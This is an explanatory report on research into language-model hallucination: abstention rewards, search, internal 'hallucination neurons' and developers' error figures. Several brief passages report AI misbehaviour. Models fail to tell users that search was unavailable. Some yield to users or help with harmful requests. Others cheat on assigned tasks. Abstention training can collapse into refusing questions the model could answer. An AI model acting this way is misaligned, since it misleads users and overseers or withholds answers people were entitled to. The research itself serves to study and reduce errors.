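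As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the predicted direction, but the two rates were not equal. At a singleton rate of 100%, the theorem permits a hallucination rate of 50% only if the models are badly calibrated, and Miao and Kearns found that calibration worsened as singletons increased. They say they used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check the inequality, because the relationship varied with the type of model and the data.

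They also fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer hallucinations.

Miao and Kearns also tested the role of calibration by deliberately making it worse. They repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. In T5-small, which has separate components for reading and writing text, this cut hallucinations by about 40% at a singleton rate of 27.65%. The repeats made the model favor facts it had learned well over uncertain ones. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same but would have kept improving without the repeats.

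The result was different for two versions of GPT-2, which has the same general design as current chatbots. Repeats late in training made them hallucinate more, while repeats at the start reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%. Worse calibration therefore doesn't reduce errors by itself, although the bound allows a badly calibrated model to make fewer.

The *Nature* version of Kalai and colleagues' paper cites this study as largely confirming their theory. The study's listed reviewers are A.K. at OpenAI and S.S.V. at Georgia Tech. Those initials and affiliations match Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the original theorem. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a replication by people with no connection to the theorem would be valuable.

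*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at least sometimes from the claim that it must do so at a particular rate. The paper points out that one version of the original bound has an error term that grows with the size of the training corpus, so the bound guarantees nothing for a large enough corpus. This does not mean that collecting more text would prevent hallucinations, because the paper also strengthens the result that some must occur and derives new minimum rates.

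*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes from the original theorem that simple statistics of the training data can be used to estimate hallucination rates if the model is well enough calibrated. Miao and Kearns used small models and artificial facts, so their results can't show how accurate such estimates would be for a commercial model. A better test would use a large base model whose training text is public. Researchers would count how often each of several thousand birthdays appears in that text, then ask the model for each birthday in proportion to its count. If the singleton rate were 20% and a well-calibrated model gave a wrong date only 5% of the time, the theorem's assumptions would not fit real birthdays. The model might, for instance, be picking up clues to the dates that a simple count misses.

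## Reducing hallucination by training, search and internal signals

The theorems don't rule out making a model abstain more often. Unlike edits to single facts, abstaining can prevent false answers to questions nobody identified in advance, but it can also withhold correct answers. Judging such a remedy requires the error rate before and after the change and the share of correct answers lost.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a reward that was higher for abstaining than for a wrong answer. They tested the models on four sets of factual questions, with and without texts from a search. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tried a similar reward on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward based on checking answers against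 retrieved documents. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) switched off a handful of units inside a model without training it.

| Model and questions | Change | Wrong | Correct | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, four sets, no search | Reward that favors abstaining over errors | 53.1% → 20.5% | 32.1% → 31.0% | 14.8% → 48.5% | All questions |
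| Same | Right-or-wrong reward | 53.1% → 63.3% | 32.1% → 36.7% | 14.8% → 0% | All questions |
| Same | Search only, no training | 53.1% → 54.1% | 32.1% → 37.7% | 14.8% → 8.2% | All questions |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four sets, with search | Reward that favors abstaining over errors | 54.1% → 18.8% | 37.7% → 44.4% | 8.2% → 36.8% | All questions |
| Same | Right-or-wrong reward | 54.1% → 47.7% | 37.7% → 52.2% | 8.2% → 0.1% | All questions |
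| Qwen2.5 7B, four sets, no search | Reward that favors abstaining over errors | 61.4% → 12.9% | 22.7% → 18.6% | 15.9% → 68.5% | All questions |
| Same | Search only, no training | 61.4% → 46.5% | 22.7% → 38.6% | 15.9% → 14.9% | All questions |
| Qwen3 4B, MedMCQA | Reward for abstaining | 32.5% → 10.3% | At most 67.5% → 48.7% | Up to 41.0% | All questions |
| Qwen3 8B, PopQA | Reward checked against documents | 77.7% → 59.8% | 22.3% → 40.2% | Not in the total | Attempted questions |
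| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | Nine neurons switched off | 50.4% → 52.8%, including refusals | 49.6% → 47.2% | Counted as wrong | All questions |

### Rewarding "I don't know"

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same question. TruthRL gives a correct reply 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong reply −1. The program then compares each reply with the others in its group:

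advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a question four times, with one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.51, the abstention 0.30 and each wrong answer −0.90. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the abstention would score −1 like the wrong answers, and all three would get an advantage of −0.58. Training would then gradually eliminate abstentions, as it did in the rows with that reward.

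Training reinforces an abstention whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, because the average reward is then below zero. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions that it would get right less than half the time, which matches the 50% confidence target for a penalty of 1. *TIAR* (2026) describes a variant by Wu and colleagues in which the user sets the target by supplying a risk score, *t*. The reward for abstaining is then 2*t* − 1. An answer that is right with probability *q* has an expected reward of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward only if *q* is greater than *t*.

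Without search, Llama answered 36.7% of questions correctly when trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The same training with TruthRL's three-way reward lowered correct answers by 5.7 points and wrong answers by 42.8 points, avoiding about 7.5 errors for each correct answer lost. With search, it avoided 3.7 errors for each correct answer lost. Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL without search lowered Llama's correct answers by only about one point, but that comparison can understate the loss because training can also improve a model's answers.

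The trade-off was much worse on MedMCQA. Qwen3's wrong answers fell by 22.2 points, but its correct answers fell by up to 18.8 points. The upper figure assumes that Qwen3 had never abstained before, in which case it avoided only 1.2 errors for each correct answer lost. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so abstaining loses more correct answers there than on questions with free answers.

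Wei and colleagues also tried simpler training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers raised Llama's rate of wrong answers without search to 75.2%. Another method trained the models to say "I don't know" to every question they had failed in all 256 attempts. Qwen2.5 then answered only 11.3% of the questions wrongly, but its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. With TruthRL, Qwen2.5 gave nearly as few wrong answers and almost twice as many correct ones.

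The trained models were still often wrong when they answered. Llama without search was wrong on 40% of the questions it attempted. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps, both models gave more wrong answers than right ones, with or without search, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

*KARL* (2026) reports that training with fixed three-way rewards can also fail completely, with the model collapsing into abstaining. When questions are hard, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and each of these groups trains the model to abstain more. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are equal, so no reply has an advantage and there is no signal to move the model back towards answering.

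Granite 3.3 2B, the other model tested on MedMCQA, behaved this way. It almost never abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, and always abstained when the reward was 0.3. But on open-ended questions in the same study, the model said "I don't know" so rarely that training had too few abstentions to reward, and hallucinations didn't fall.

The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives 1 point for a correct answer or an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. A model could earn full marks by abstaining on everything. According to the paper, it doesn't because keeping its confident correct answers requires a smaller change in its behavior. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on the multiple-choice test GPQA. This kind of accuracy can rise even if a model learns no new facts,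 because likely errors aren't counted when the model abstains instead.

### What search changes

A model without search has to recall facts from its training. If it has search, software finds a few relevant texts and adds them to the prompt, and the model has to read them correctly. These texts can include facts that the training text never contained, such as a person's birthday. But a page may be about someone else with the same name, or it may be out of date. For example, a model that accurately reads an article from 2023 will still name Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, a job he no longer holds.

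Search without further training helped Qwen2.5 much more than Llama. Llama's correct answers rose by 5.6 points, but its wrong answers also rose slightly because it abstained less. On MuSiQue, Llama's wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. Retrieving a text on the right subject may have made Llama more likely to answer even when the text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Wei and colleagues also note that retrieved documents can be false.

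The best results for Llama came from combining search with a reward that distinguishes abstaining from being wrong. To see why the two work well together, suppose search finds the right page for 900 of 1,000 questions, and the model misreads 45 of those pages. If it guesses on the other 100 questions and gets 20 right, it makes 125 errors in total. If it abstains on all 100, it makes 45 errors but loses the 20 correct answers. Abstaining can prevent those 45 errors only if the model can tell when it has misread a page.

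Models often misread long or technical sources. On HalluHard, about a quarter of the claims that Claude Opus 4.5 made with search and a sound reference were still unsupported by the source.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adapts the reward to models that search. The training program first estimates the chance, *p*, that the model will answer a given question correctly. A correct answer then earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 1 − *p*. Abstaining earns 0.7 points if *p* is 0.3, more than the 0.3 expected from answering, but only 0.2 if *p* is 0.8. The estimate can become outdated, which is a weakness. If training raises the model's chance on a question from 0.3 to 0.6, abstaining still earns 0.7 rather than 0.4. The method also adjusts the reward when the model abstains too often or too rarely across a batch, which may offset this.

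Search tools can also fail, and a model may not tell the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company disabled search on tasks that normally require it, then counted how often the final reply failed to mention that search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. The ratio doesn't show how often a user would meet the problem, because it would be the same for rates of 50% and 5% as for 1% and 0.1%.

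### Internal signals that govern guessing

ROME changes the answer to one question. Other researchers have looked for internal signals that affect whether a model answers at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a "can't answer" signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default. When a name seems familiar, other signals switch it off.

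This arrangement fails if the model recognizes a name but doesn't have the fact the user wants. Adam Kalai's birthday could be such a case, since his name appears on many papers. However, nobody has traced DeepSeek-V3's answers in this way. This kind of failure would also fit HalluHard's finding that models made things up more often about obscure real papers than about invented ones.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for smaller units: individual neurons, meaning the numbers in the middle of an MLP layer, between its two weight matrices. They asked six models TriviaQA questions ten times each and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize wrong answers from these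 measurements, with a penalty that forced it to ignore most neurons. The neurons whose activity pointed to a wrong answer, which they call H-neurons, made up less than 0.1% of each model's neurons.

On new TriviaQA answers, half of them false, these classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time. Classifiers that used the same number of random neurons were right 56% to 68% of the time, so other neurons also carried information about errors. On questions about invented things, the H-neuron classifiers' accuracy reached 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but was only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

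If 5% of a product's answers were false, and a classifier correctly judged 77% of both true and false answers, only about 15% of the answers it flagged as false would actually be false.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow false passages, abandon right answers when a user objected, and help with harmful requests. Lower factors generally made all four less likely. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. The effect was weaker in larger models and sometimes reversed at intermediate factors.

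Whether less compliance is an improvement depends on what the model should do when a passage conflicts with what it has learned. One of the four tests gives the model a passage with an invented fact and counts following the passage as a failure. But a system that summarizes documents or answers from search results is often supposed to follow them, so turning down these neurons could make it less faithful to its sources.

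The four tests don't measure how many false answers the models give to ordinary questions. Gao and colleagues warn that turning the neurons down is not enough to reduce hallucinations while keeping a model useful.

Cavus and colleagues tested this on two models with 4 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, they selected nine of 348,160 neurons and switched them off, which lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, switching off seven neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. The grader marked both false answers and refusals as wrong, so the test could not show whether some false answers had become refusals.

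They confirmed that the selected neurons help to detect errors. However, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected across three question sets on Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons the method had passed over. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced noticeably different lists, and no neuron appeared on the lists for all three question sets. These results are good evidence that there is no small, unique set of hallucination neurons that an engineer could remove.

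### Errors despite knowing the facts

Training a model to abstain helps most when the model is uncertain, and search is most useful for facts it lacks. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that remain when a model has the facts it needs. The models could not use search in either part of the paper's July 2026 test, TrapQA.

The first part contains 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a biography that broadly fits both people, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist matches the whole description. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% when the options gave only the scientists' names. Hu and colleagues also asked the models about the relevant facts separately, and many errors occurred even though the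 model had answered those separate questions correctly.

The second part contains 500 everyday choices in which one option is tempting but violates a practical constraint. For example, a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Walking is tempting because the distance is short, but the car has to get there too. Gemini got 18 questions wrong (3.6%), GPT 44 (8.8%), Claude 81 (16.2%) and DeepSeek 182 (36.4%).

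Hu and colleagues explain these errors by how often associations occur in the training text. Suppose that, of all mentions of two scientists, 80% are of scientist A and 20% are of scientist B. The relevant topic comes up in 60% of A's mentions and 30% of B's. The weights are then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for A and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for B. If nothing else counts, the model chooses A with a probability of 89%, even when the description fits only B.

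The theory assumes that the decisive fact in the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. This assumption can't be right in most cases, because the weakest configuration chose the correct scientist about 63% of the time and the best more than 97%. The theory may still describe what happens when a model fails.

Fan and colleagues would probably call many of these mistakes reasoning errors rather than hallucinations. Either way, adding the relevant fact to the prompt or the weights can't fix them, because the model already has it. It might work better to have the model check each option against each stated condition before it answers, but TrapQA doesn't test that directly.

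### What developers report about current models

Developers' figures often leave out the total or the share of abstentions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors in earlier models. The system card reports "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest reductions when the models had little time to reason. Because OpenAI chose difficult conversations, it warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. These rates also can't be compared with the 4.2% hallucination rate in Astra's launch post, which comes from a different evaluation.

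OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that the company trained these cheaper models with similar methods and that they share Astra's advances in factuality. But on 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed the version of Luna in free ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures in OpenAI's own tests, though fewer than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenAI's health tests, the average answer was about 12% shorter. A hallucination rate measured at a model's launch may therefore no longer apply a few weeks later, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

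Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, summarized in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, are more informative. On a multilingual set of factual questions, the model answered 12.1% wrongly and expressed uncertainty about 55.2%. It answered the remaining 32.7% correctly, so about 27% of its attempted answers were wrong. In a separate test, it rejected false premises 80.0% of the time.

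Artificial Analysis independently tested Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it a net score of 48 on AA-Omniscience. That score is consistent with wrong answers to anywhere from none to 26% of the questions. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan, a testing company, has examined the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The results it gives are for how often the models cheat on assigned tasks, not how often their answers are false.

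### How close any model has come to zero

No general-purpose model has been shown to answer a broad range of questions without hallucinating. The lowest hallucination rates come from narrow tests or from scoring claims individually. For example, GPT-5.5 got only 0.3% of HalluWorld's chess questions wrong, but the prompt included the board position.

In 2025, OpenAI reported an error rate of 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to Aigazine, this was the share of claims that were wrong, and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. Small rates per claim add up in long answers, so if each claim has an independent 0.8% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has a 7.7% chance of containing an error. On HalluHard, the same model with search had an average failure rate of 38.2%. HalluHard uses harder questions and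 also counts true claims with bad citations as failures, so both results can be right.

Among current models, Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the best independent results on hallucination. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience and calls it the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) also describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. But Artificial Analysis's own results page listed hallucination rates of 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

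Voss's 4.2% could be a slightly different measurement of the share of all questions that Carbon answers wrongly, which is about 4.6% in the published figures, or it could be Argon's rate mistakenly attributed to Carbon. In the published figures, Carbon leaves about 37% of the questions unanswered or only partly right, and about one in 14 of its attempted answers is still wrong. Its makers designed the questions to be difficult.
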